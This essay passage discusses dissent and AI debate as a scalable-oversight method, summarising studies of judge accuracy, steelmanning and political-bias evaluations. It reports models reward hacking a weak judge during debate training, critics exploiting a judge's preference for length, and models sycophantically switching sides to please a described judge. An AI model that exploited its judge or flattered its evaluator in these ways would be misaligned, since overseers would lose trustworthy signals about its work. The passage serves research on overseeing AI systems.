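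John Stuart Mill also answered the claim that discussion does harm. He argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, which people need to discuss as much as whether it is true. Even a true belief, he thought, becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. People then remember the words but forget most of their meaning. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely praised the command to love their neighbours as themselves but in practice followed the customs of their class or nation.

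These replies work better against censorship than against a teacher who chooses a different exercise. Mill said that he objected to people deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not to their feeling sure of a doctrine. Pupils who can find the defences of slavery in a library can still hear that side. A school can also discuss whether the exercise would do harm without holding it. Mill did want teachers to make the objections to accepted truths vivid, but he thought the benefit of everyone recognising the truth outweighed the loss of real opponents.

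Mill also said little about whom an argument might hurt. He was mainly concerned with what people lose when they can't hear an opinion, and he was suspicious of complaints about offence, because any forceful attack on an opinion offends those who hold it. But a pupil who hears that her family belonged in chains is hearing an attack on her family as well as on her opinion. In the next chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill recognises that the setting can make speech harmful. He would let a newspaper claim that corn-dealers starve the poor, but would let the law punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. A classroom is very different from a mob, but the example shows that someone can defend the freedom to publish an argument without defending its use everywhere.

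The teacher could have the class read what defenders of slavery said and how their opponents replied. Pupils who read Norris on the singing and dancing, and then Wilberforce on the lash, can see how Norris used a true sentence to defend a terrible practice. They may recognise the method when a company describes how it treats workers or animals. This falls short of Mill's ideal of a sincere opponent, but it is enough for pupils to learn why the defence fails.

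Widespread agreement does not show that a question is settled, because people may agree on something nobody has challenged. Mill allowed people to presume that an opinion is true when others have had every opportunity to contest it and have failed to refute it. The view that slavery is wrong passes this test unusually well, since defenders of slavery had money, newspapers, pulpits and seats in legislatures for generations. Many people are just as sure that eating meat is acceptable, but most of them have never heard anyone argue capably against it.

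## What judges gain from debates between AI models

Experiments on AI debate can usually show whether people reached the right answer, because they use questions with known answers. Most of the experiments on dissenters and on balanced arguments could not show this.

### How an AI debate works

In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models, which may be copies of the same one, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing. That model wins and the other loses, and training makes the models more likely to do whatever wins. After training, people can skip the debate and use a model's opening answer, because training against a strong opponent should have taught it to start with one it can defend.

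The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, whereas in a courtroom somebody has to defend each side. Many later experiments are closer to a courtroom because the researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any earlier statement and been wrong. The debate ends when one debater gives up because nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

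The debaters in the Alaska and Bali example follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters, so a short debate could in principle settle a question too large for the judge to examine. Suppose, to adapt another of the paper's examples, that two models disagree about how many of the 1,024 people on a casualty list were civilians. Alice says 700, and Bob says that is false. Alice must then say how many were civilians in each half of the list. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then does the same for that half. After ten splits they are arguing about one person, and the judge can check that person's record instead of all 1,024. Bob, however, has to know the list well enough to pick a wrong figure every time.

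Irving and colleagues also make this point with an analogy from computer science. A judge limited to quick calculations can check a single model's answer only if it comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists think is a much larger class than the problems with short proofs. The comparison is only an analogy because real models do not debate perfectly.

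The researchers also used an informal game to test their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could see the photograph but the judge could not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In the researchers' example, a debater who claims that a cat is a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, perhaps as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it, so each new lie has to fit more facts. They found it extremely difficult to lie as long as the players knew how to play. But the judge could always see the disputed pixel in the end, and the researchers note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

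### Consultancy and the first experiments

In consultancy, researchers usually give the single model a wrong answer to defend half the time, and the judge can normally ask it questions. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time, so consultancy is fairly easy to beat. It resembles hearing one persuasive campaigner who may be defending a falsehood, but it is a poor stand-in for hearing an ordinary adviser.

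The only experiment in the original debate paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that written debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael's team attributed the difference to the length of the debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions, and the fact that their judges could not read the story at all. Akbir Khan and colleagues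 reported in 2024 that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became stronger. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly in tasks where the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject about which they already had opinions. Thirty-four judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of it. They assessed whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered once, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o models that could cite sources, and then answered again.

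| Sessions | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Judge began right, consultant right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Judge began right, consultant wrong | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Judge began wrong, consultant right | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Judge began wrong, consultant wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |

Judges who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Those who accepted the scientific consensus gave it up more often, in about 60 per cent of such sessions.

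Even when judges heard only one advocate, consultants with the right answer had some advantage, since they persuaded three-quarters of the judges who began wrong. Consultancy still lowered accuracy slightly because more judges began right than wrong. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer had 140 chances to mislead a judge who was right, while those arguing for the right answer had only 83 chances to correct a judge who was wrong.

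These figures also give a rough idea of when a second advocate is worth having. Judges finished with the right answer in about 84 per cent of sessions with a right consultant, 37 per cent of sessions with a wrong one, and 70 per cent of debates. Judges like these would do better with a single consultant than with a debate if the consultant were right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The estimate is crude, because people might trust a consultant more or less if they knew its record. But it suggests that hearing an opponent helps judges when the first advocate is wrong, though it makes them less accurate when that advocate is right.

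Debate mainly helped judges who were already right to keep the right answer. Among judges who began right and were very confident, 13.1 per cent switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7 per cent after consultancy. Among those who began wrong and were very confident, 33.3 per cent switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9 per cent after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate, but it also rose with consultancy, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

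Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their accuracy, using a score on which lower is better. Always reporting 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after consultancy was a misleading guide to whether they were right.

### Human judges and AI judges

The debaters in that study could cite sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no documents that the judges lacked. They relied instead on the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, knowing more about the subject than non-experts. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks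 supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, and each person judged one case. The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate comes from one condition, so it rests on roughly a hundred people. They began below 50 per cent on questions with two possible answers, so guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Debate raised it by only about eight points more than that. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a reliable change.

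The results for AI judges were more mixed. The table compares their accuracy with that of the human judges when the researchers had not told the models to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

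Of the four changes, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the sharp decline for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, which could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, rather than when it has to overturn a belief.

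Some AI judges also resisted correction. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after a debate, and when they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly. Both results are roughly what biased assimilation would predict. But the researchers also told the judge to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that the researchers had given human-like backgrounds and beliefs did better than people. They were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent.

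Several judges together sometimes did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, discussion favoured the majority, and a lone judge with the right answer gave in somewhat more often than a lone judge with the wrong one (25.8 against 17.7 per cent). Panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds showed the opposite tendency. Adding more copies of one model will not reveal any moral blind spot they share.

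### Which advantages over the judge matter

A debater can have an advantage over the judge because it has read more or because it reasons better. If only the debater has read the story they are debating, it can quote the line that settles the question. If both have read it, the debater has to notice something the judge missed, and the judge has to be able to recognise that it matters.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who could see all the information. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The solver and critic chose their own positions, so the comparison with consultancy was fairer than usual. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score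 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and much of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong ones.

In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. It tended to report the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues say that five combinations support this explanation but cannot establish it, and that they cannot fully separate it from differences in the models' general ability.

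A good critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. In a moral argument, a parallel case such as the one about newborn babies gives the listener something similar to check.

In the same study, letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit. Someone with ten minutes for a moral question might therefore do better to ask for one strong objection and check it than to read a long exchange, though nobody has tested this on moral questions.

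Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, doubt that a weak judge should have to choose between two experts who will not change their positions. In their method, two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step on which they disagree. After each round, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with debate.

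A judge can do better with experts who cooperate than with experts who debate, even if she understands nothing they say. Suppose she accepts any answer the experts agree on and guesses when they disagree. In a debate the experts never agree, so she is right half the time. If cooperating experts agree on the right answer in 40 per cent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 15 per cent, and disagree in the rest, she is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

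This leaves the judge dependent on the experts. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. When both models settle on the same wrong answer, the judge no longer hears any objection to it. Fuller and Randall wanted opposing advocates partly to stop an inquiry from closing too soon. That danger seems greater on moral questions, where two models with similar training may share an opinion and leave it unchallenged.

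Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model, as the original proposal intended. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. A model rewarded for satisfying a weak judge tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When they trained the same model to act as a critic too, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without a critic.

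The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, although the limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining its objections clearly. They think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless designers restrict the players. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

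### Measuring a gain when nobody knows the answer

Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers and kept them out of training, so they could see that accuracy was falling while approval rose. If the model had been arguing about whether a war was just, rising approval would have looked like success. They list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need a method like debate, but tested only mathematics.

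Other researchers are also cautious about generalizing their results. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to subjects where no program can check the answer. Carro and colleagues warn that their questions were simple in structure and that no outside experts verified the statements. An earlier experiment by Carro's group, on moral dilemmas, measured how persuasive the debaters were. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether the central assumption of debate would hold for statements that people cannot easily fact-check.

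Irving and colleagues had raised this doubt too. "It is easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions", they wrote, even for someone who believes debate can be used to tell a cat from a dog. They wondered whether a debate could move people away from mistaken moral feelings, and suggested testing it on subjects where people's unaided answers are often biased.

Their explanation of why debate works requires the argument to end in something the judge can check. A debate about how much a hen's suffering matters may never reach such a point, like the debate about a coin that nobody reveals. The condition that Elasky and colleagues found is also hard to apply, because although a critic may know more than the judge about hens, nobody can test whether it is better at deciding how much hens matter.

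Debate also follows one line of argument, while a moral judgment usually has to combine several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. In the ten-consideration example, Alice could say that four considerations favour the practice and six count against it, and Bob could dispute a single item. This works because each item changes the odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. But moral considerations often affect each other. A punch is a serious wrong in the street but part of the sport in a boxing ring, so the judge cannot decide how much the injury counts without considering consent. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method gives the right result when considerations do not simply add up.

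In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that a test of debate on moral questions needs some source of truth. One partial source he suggested is a pair of experts who agree on an answer, one of whom is made to argue against it. With slavery, nearly every judge already has the right answer, so the test could show only whether debate makes their answers worse. The test would be more informative on questions where experts agree and most judges do not share their view, but the result would be only as good as the experts.

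The other is to use cases in which people know that something should make no difference. Irving cited an experiment in which employers responded less often to applications with black-sounding names, although the résumés were otherwise identical. People can see that this is wrong without knowing how good the applicant is. Researchers could ask judges to assess both versions of a case and see whether a debate narrows the gap between their assessments. They could do the same with a war by swapping the names of the two countries. A judge who treats both versions alike may still be wrong about both. The researchers must also agree beforehand on what is irrelevant. In a dispute about eating meat, one side may think species is as irrelevant as a name on a résumé, while the other thinks it is decisive.

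Researchers can also ask judges for their opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues propose. If the last statement still makes them switch sides, the debate has not settled the question. Researchers can use this test without knowing the right answer, but a stubborn judge would pass it easily. Judges' confidence is a worse measure. When judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 began wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

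These experiments study people more than machines. Irving said that nobody on OpenAI's debate project had experience running experiments on people, and he was then working on a paper with Amanda Askell about why AI safety needs social scientists.

Irving also told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped debate would approximate the answer people would give if they could think about a question for a very long time, consider every counterargument and remove the inconsistencies in their views. Philosophers call the end state of this process reflective equilibrium. He said that whether debate achieves this is a complicated question.

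Researchers could apply a modest version of that standard by asking people to judge some moral questions before and after a short debate, then having them study the same questions for several weeks. The debate would count as a gain for anyone it had moved towards the view they eventually reached, so two people could both gain and still disagree. The later study would have to draw on sources other than the debate. Otherwise, the test might show only that the same arguments had persuaded the same people twice.

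## Whether an AI can find or write the strongest opposing case

Someone who asks a chatbot a moral question usually consults a single model rather than hearing a debate. Suppose a town council asks an AI model whether the town's schools should keep buying eggs from caged hens, and gives it a brief written by an association of farmers who use cages. Nobody has sent the council the case against cages, so the model has to find or write it.

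The model could first look for what the farmers left out, and then search for the best real opponents of cages. Next, in a fresh conversation, it could write a *steelman*, the strongest version of the opponents' position, which the writer need not hold. It could check whether opponents of cages would accept the steelman as their own view, and only then weigh the two cases. Any of these steps can go wrong, and researchers and AI developers have tested some of them, mostly on models released in 2024 and 2025.

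### Noticing what the farmers left out

A model starts with an advantage over most listeners because its training probably covered many arguments about animals, including the one about newborn babies. It can check in turn which harms the farmers mention, whose testimony they quote, which principles they rely on and which comparisons they avoid.

The farmers' brief may also slant the model's own answer. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of how much a question's wording biases the answer. OpenAI staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On the US border, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".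 GPT-5 thinking, itself one of the models tested, graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The closest to the council's problem is asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one perspective or omitting others when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal ones. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses show any political bias, partly because few people ask about politics. The test used single questions, and a long, calm, well-written brief might influence a model more or less than an angry sentence.

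The council can reduce the risk by asking the model for a list of omissions before asking for its opinion. In the experiment by Brenner and colleagues, a similar question removed more than half of the bias. The list will contain some false alarms, because a model asked for gaps will nearly always name a few. For example, the farmers may not have mentioned a disease because cages make no difference to it. The model should look up each item before using it as an objection.

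### Searching for opponents or writing their case from memory

The model can look for people who have argued against cages, or it can write the argument itself from what it learned in training. The two methods have different strengths.

| Kind of consideration | Searching for real opponents | Writing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about particular events | Finds them if somebody has published them | Misses recent or private ones and may invent others |
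| Testimony | Finds the words of people who were there | Can only imagine it |
| Principles | Finds those that opponents actually hold | Can supply any principle it has read about |
| Parallel cases | Finds the familiar ones | Can make up new ones to fit the argument |
| Replies to this brief | Rarely finds any | Can write them at once |

Norris's sentence about singing and dancing on the slave ships shows how the methods can work together. A model given the sentence in 1789 might have flagged "promoted" as an odd word and raised the possibility that the crews had used force. It could not have supplied the fact that they used the lash. But it could have suggested what a member of Parliament should ask the surgeons, and a search of their testimony could have found the answer.

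Of the ten considerations, the farmers present the four that favour cages. Suppose the model remembers three of the six objections and a search finds four, including two the model remembered. A naive listener ends at 60 per cent confidence in cages if the model relies on memory, 50 per cent if it relies on the search, and 40 per cent if it uses both. The right figure is 31 per cent. If the model uses both and also invents two convincing objections, she ends at 23 per cent, which is too low by almost as much as 40 per cent is too high.

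A model can safely invent a parallel case, because the listener can test the argument without believing that the case happened. But an invented death rate deceives the listener, even if no one intended it to. The model should therefore give a source for every factual claim in its steelman and label any example it has made up.

An AI that writes even-handedly may still gather one-sided sources. A search engine may rank the most quotable opponents of cages above the best informed, or return only the farmers' descriptions of the cages. Ten articles may also repeat one report, and the model may count them as ten pieces of evidence. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources.

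### Arguing against the model's usual answer

A model's context, the text it works from as it writes, includes its own earlier answers. If it has already told the council that cages are acceptable, it may write an opposing case that doesn't seriously challenge that answer. The council can avoid this by starting a new conversation that includes the question and the considerations from the search, but not the farmers' rhetoric or the model's first opinion. After the model has written the case, the council can show it the brief and ask for a reply.

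Leanings that come from training persist in a new conversation. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studies how such leanings affect the way models argue. The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her work for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and were told to take a clear side. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its prior stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145.

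In some of the experiments, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge designed to disagree with its prior stance. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, though they seldom gave up their prior stance when they had no description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had one.

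Carro and colleagues describe picking the easier side as sycophancy, but they had told the models to convince the judge, so a model that did this was also following instructions. A model that knows the councillors are fond of the local farmers might likewise soften the case against cages. The council can guard against this by not telling the model who will read the steelman.

The real judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no assigned personality. Each debater made three statements of up to about 200 words. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, best known from chess, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, o3 was the most persuasive, with a rating of 111, and Gemini the least, with −88. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior stance than against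 it. When they had no opponent, they also persuaded the judge more often by arguing for their prior stance than against it.

The size of this gap varied between models. In debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when each defended its prior stance, but its persuasiveness fell much more than o3's when each argued the other side. Someone choosing a model to write an opposing case should therefore test how well it argues against its prior stance.

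Finally, the researchers had GPT-5-chat compare arguments in pairs. Each pair came from a single model and concerned one question, with one argument supporting that model's prior stance and the other opposing it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It more often rated the argument against the prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

### Why the better arguments lost

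The models apparently wrote better arguments for the side that lost more often. Carro and colleagues suggest this may resemble lying in people, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. They say it is unclear how far the comparison applies to AI.

A simpler explanation is that the losing side often had the worse case. Many of the dilemmas are not hard. One is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, and another is whether a judge should take a bribe. A model that usually answers "no" has to defend fraud or bribery when it argues against its prior stance. Its argument may be well organised and still deserve to lose.

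The judge may also have agreed with the debaters from the start. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, it chose the same answer to a question in 84.5 per cent of its decisions on average, whichever model defended it. In the extreme case where the judge and all the debaters preferred the same answers, a debater arguing for its prior stance would win about 85 per cent of the time, even if the stance did nothing to improve its arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own views seem to have played a substantial part. They had the models argue both sides, which controls for differences in debating skill but doesn't show whether a debater won because of its prior stance or because it had the better case. Comparing only questions on which the debaters' prior stances differed would help to separate the two.

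The quality ratings are encouraging for an AI that has to write its own opposing case. A model that leans towards cages can probably still write a clear argument against them. But the grader compared how well the arguments used evidence, not whether the evidence was real. The debate results also raise the concern that a model may write an excellent case against its usual answer and then, as judge, return to that answer. If it does, the council can't tell whether the opposing case was weak or the model was biased.

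A model's usual answer also may not be a belief. The four models answered very consistently, averaging between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0, for a model that always answers the same way, to about 1.10, for one that chooses at random among three responses. But a model might repeat an answer because its training rewarded that answer, and the instruction to take a clear side would hide any doubt. Carro and colleagues call their own method "relatively weak". They cite Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that a good test of a model's beliefs should exclude subjective questions, because accuracy is one of their criteria and nobody can score it on such questions. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can be sincere in the way that Nemeth's authentic dissenters were.

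### Whether opponents would accept the steelman

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its written answers from a person's. In Caplan's version, someone writes as if they held an opposing view, and people who really hold it try to spot the impostor.

The council could show 20 opponents of cages two statements, one by a real opponent and one by the model, and ask each reader which is which. If the readers can't tell, about ten will guess correctly, and 15 or more will do so only about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high would therefore be good evidence that the model had failed. A lower score would be weaker evidence that it had succeeded, because even if each reader had a 60 per cent chance of spotting the model's statement, only about one panel in eight would score 15 or more.

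A steelman that passes the test sounds like its side, but it may not be the strongest version of that side's case. Readers may accept a string of familiar slogans and reject a better argument because they have never heard anyone make it. The council should also ask them whether they would be content to have the model's statement represent them, and what they would add. A reader who has worked on an egg farm might add a fact that the model didn't find.

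Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, names passing this test as a goal in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support". But it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, rather than supporters of each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers too.

Its evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. A pair might ask for one essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one defending the Republicans'. The grader judged whether a model had helped with both in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence.

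| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published these scores while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude with Anthropic's grader. But the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any standing instructions. Anthropic says such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

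The choice of grader mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar evaluation. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so the higher rate doesn't show that they grade better than people. Their biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one of them looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

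A model could also score well for even-handedness if it wrote equally weak essays for both parties, because the grader compared the two answers with each other. A council that wants the best case against cages needs to know how the model's essay compares with the best that real opponents have written.

Anthropic separately measured how often responses acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Acknowledging the other side is usually good, but it can weaken a steelman. Mill complained of teachers who present opposing arguments together with their refutations, and a model does the same when it follows every objection to cages with "however". It should leave the counterarguments until it weighs the two cases.

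Ordinary users may notice a slant that an AI grader misses. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. After a small change to their instructions, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. But trust is also an imperfect measure, because people may trust a bland answer that leaves out the most uncomfortable objection.

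### Judging the two cases

When the model compares the farmers' brief with its own steelman, the order in which it reads them may affect the verdict. In the debates where models took turns, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models, even though the models had swapped places. The steelman would normally come second. The council can have the model judge once in each order, each time in a new conversation, and distrust a verdict that changes.

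A model judging the two cases may also favour the steelman if it wrote that case itself. Carro and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests for self-recognition bias and for political even-handedness. One precaution is to rewrite both cases in the same plain style before the model judges them, although this could make a witness's own words less forceful.

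The council could also ask a second model to challenge the first one's verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models challenge each other over the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided readers of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. Two models each gave a verdict with reasons, without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and could change its own, for up to four rounds. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict, as a percentage of all 1,000 dilemmas.

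| Model | Facing GPT-4.1 | Facing Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Facing Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2% | – | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.2% | 33.3% | – |

These figures understate the difference, because the models often agreed from the start and had no reason to change their verdicts. On the 339 dilemmas where Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9 per cent.

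GPT-4.1's apparent firmness depended on whether it answered first. When the models answered one after the other and Claude went first, the two agreed within the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when neither could see the other's answer. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed within that round only about 40 per cent of the time, and Claude showed almost no tendency to copy a verdict from the same round. GPT-4.1 apparently stuck to a verdict it had already given, but tended to copy another model's if it had not yet given one.

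If the council's model behaves like GPT-4.1, asking for its opinion before it has read the steelman may make it stick to that opinion. Giving it another model's verdict first may lead it to copy that verdict. It should therefore read both cases in a conversation that contains no verdicts. Better instructions may not be enough. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. The researchers ran each experiment once and note that newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates may not hold.

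Each of the forum's dilemmas also came from only one party to the quarrel, and a second model can't supply facts that party left out. Suppose a woman writes that her brother refuses to repay a loan, but leaves out that she once called the money a gift. A second model can argue that families often misunderstand each other about money, and can even guess that she called it a gift, but it can't find out whether she did. All three models could agree about the case with only her account to go on. The forum allows readers to answer that they need more information, and a model should give that answer when the verdict depends on what the brother would say.

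### When models miss the same thing

A second model is most useful if it includes points that the first one omits. Suppose a model omits the killing of male chicks from 30 per cent of the cases it writes against cages. If a second model omits it equally often but independently, both will omit it only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if the second model is a copy that omits it whenever the first does.

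Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between. The three models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study used the dilemmas that had most divided human readers, yet any two models agreed at once on more than half of them. When two models gave the same verdict, they also appealed to about three of the same five values on average. But GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two appealed more to empathetic dialogue. The study did not test copies of one model against each other.

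An easier way to look for variety is to have one model play many people. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 500 invented identities that varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. The models judged 131 disputes from the same Reddit forum on a scale from 1 (blame the narrator) to 5 (blame the others). The researchers had picked disputes on which human ratings averaged 3. With three of the four models, every group of identities averaged below 3. An authoritarian right-wing identity led a model to blame the narrator more than a libertarian left-wing one did, but both leaned towards blaming the narrator.

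The lean was small, with GPT-4o averaging 2.86 when it had no assigned identity. It may depend on how researchers choose the disputes and word the question. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, GPT-4.1 leaned the other way, clearing the narrator in 79 to 85 per cent of its first verdicts, so these results don't show that AI models generally blame the narrator. But a model playing hundreds of characters can evidently keep the same bias in all of them, so a council that asks it to answer as a farmer, a vet and a vegetarian shouldn't count the answers as three independent opinions.

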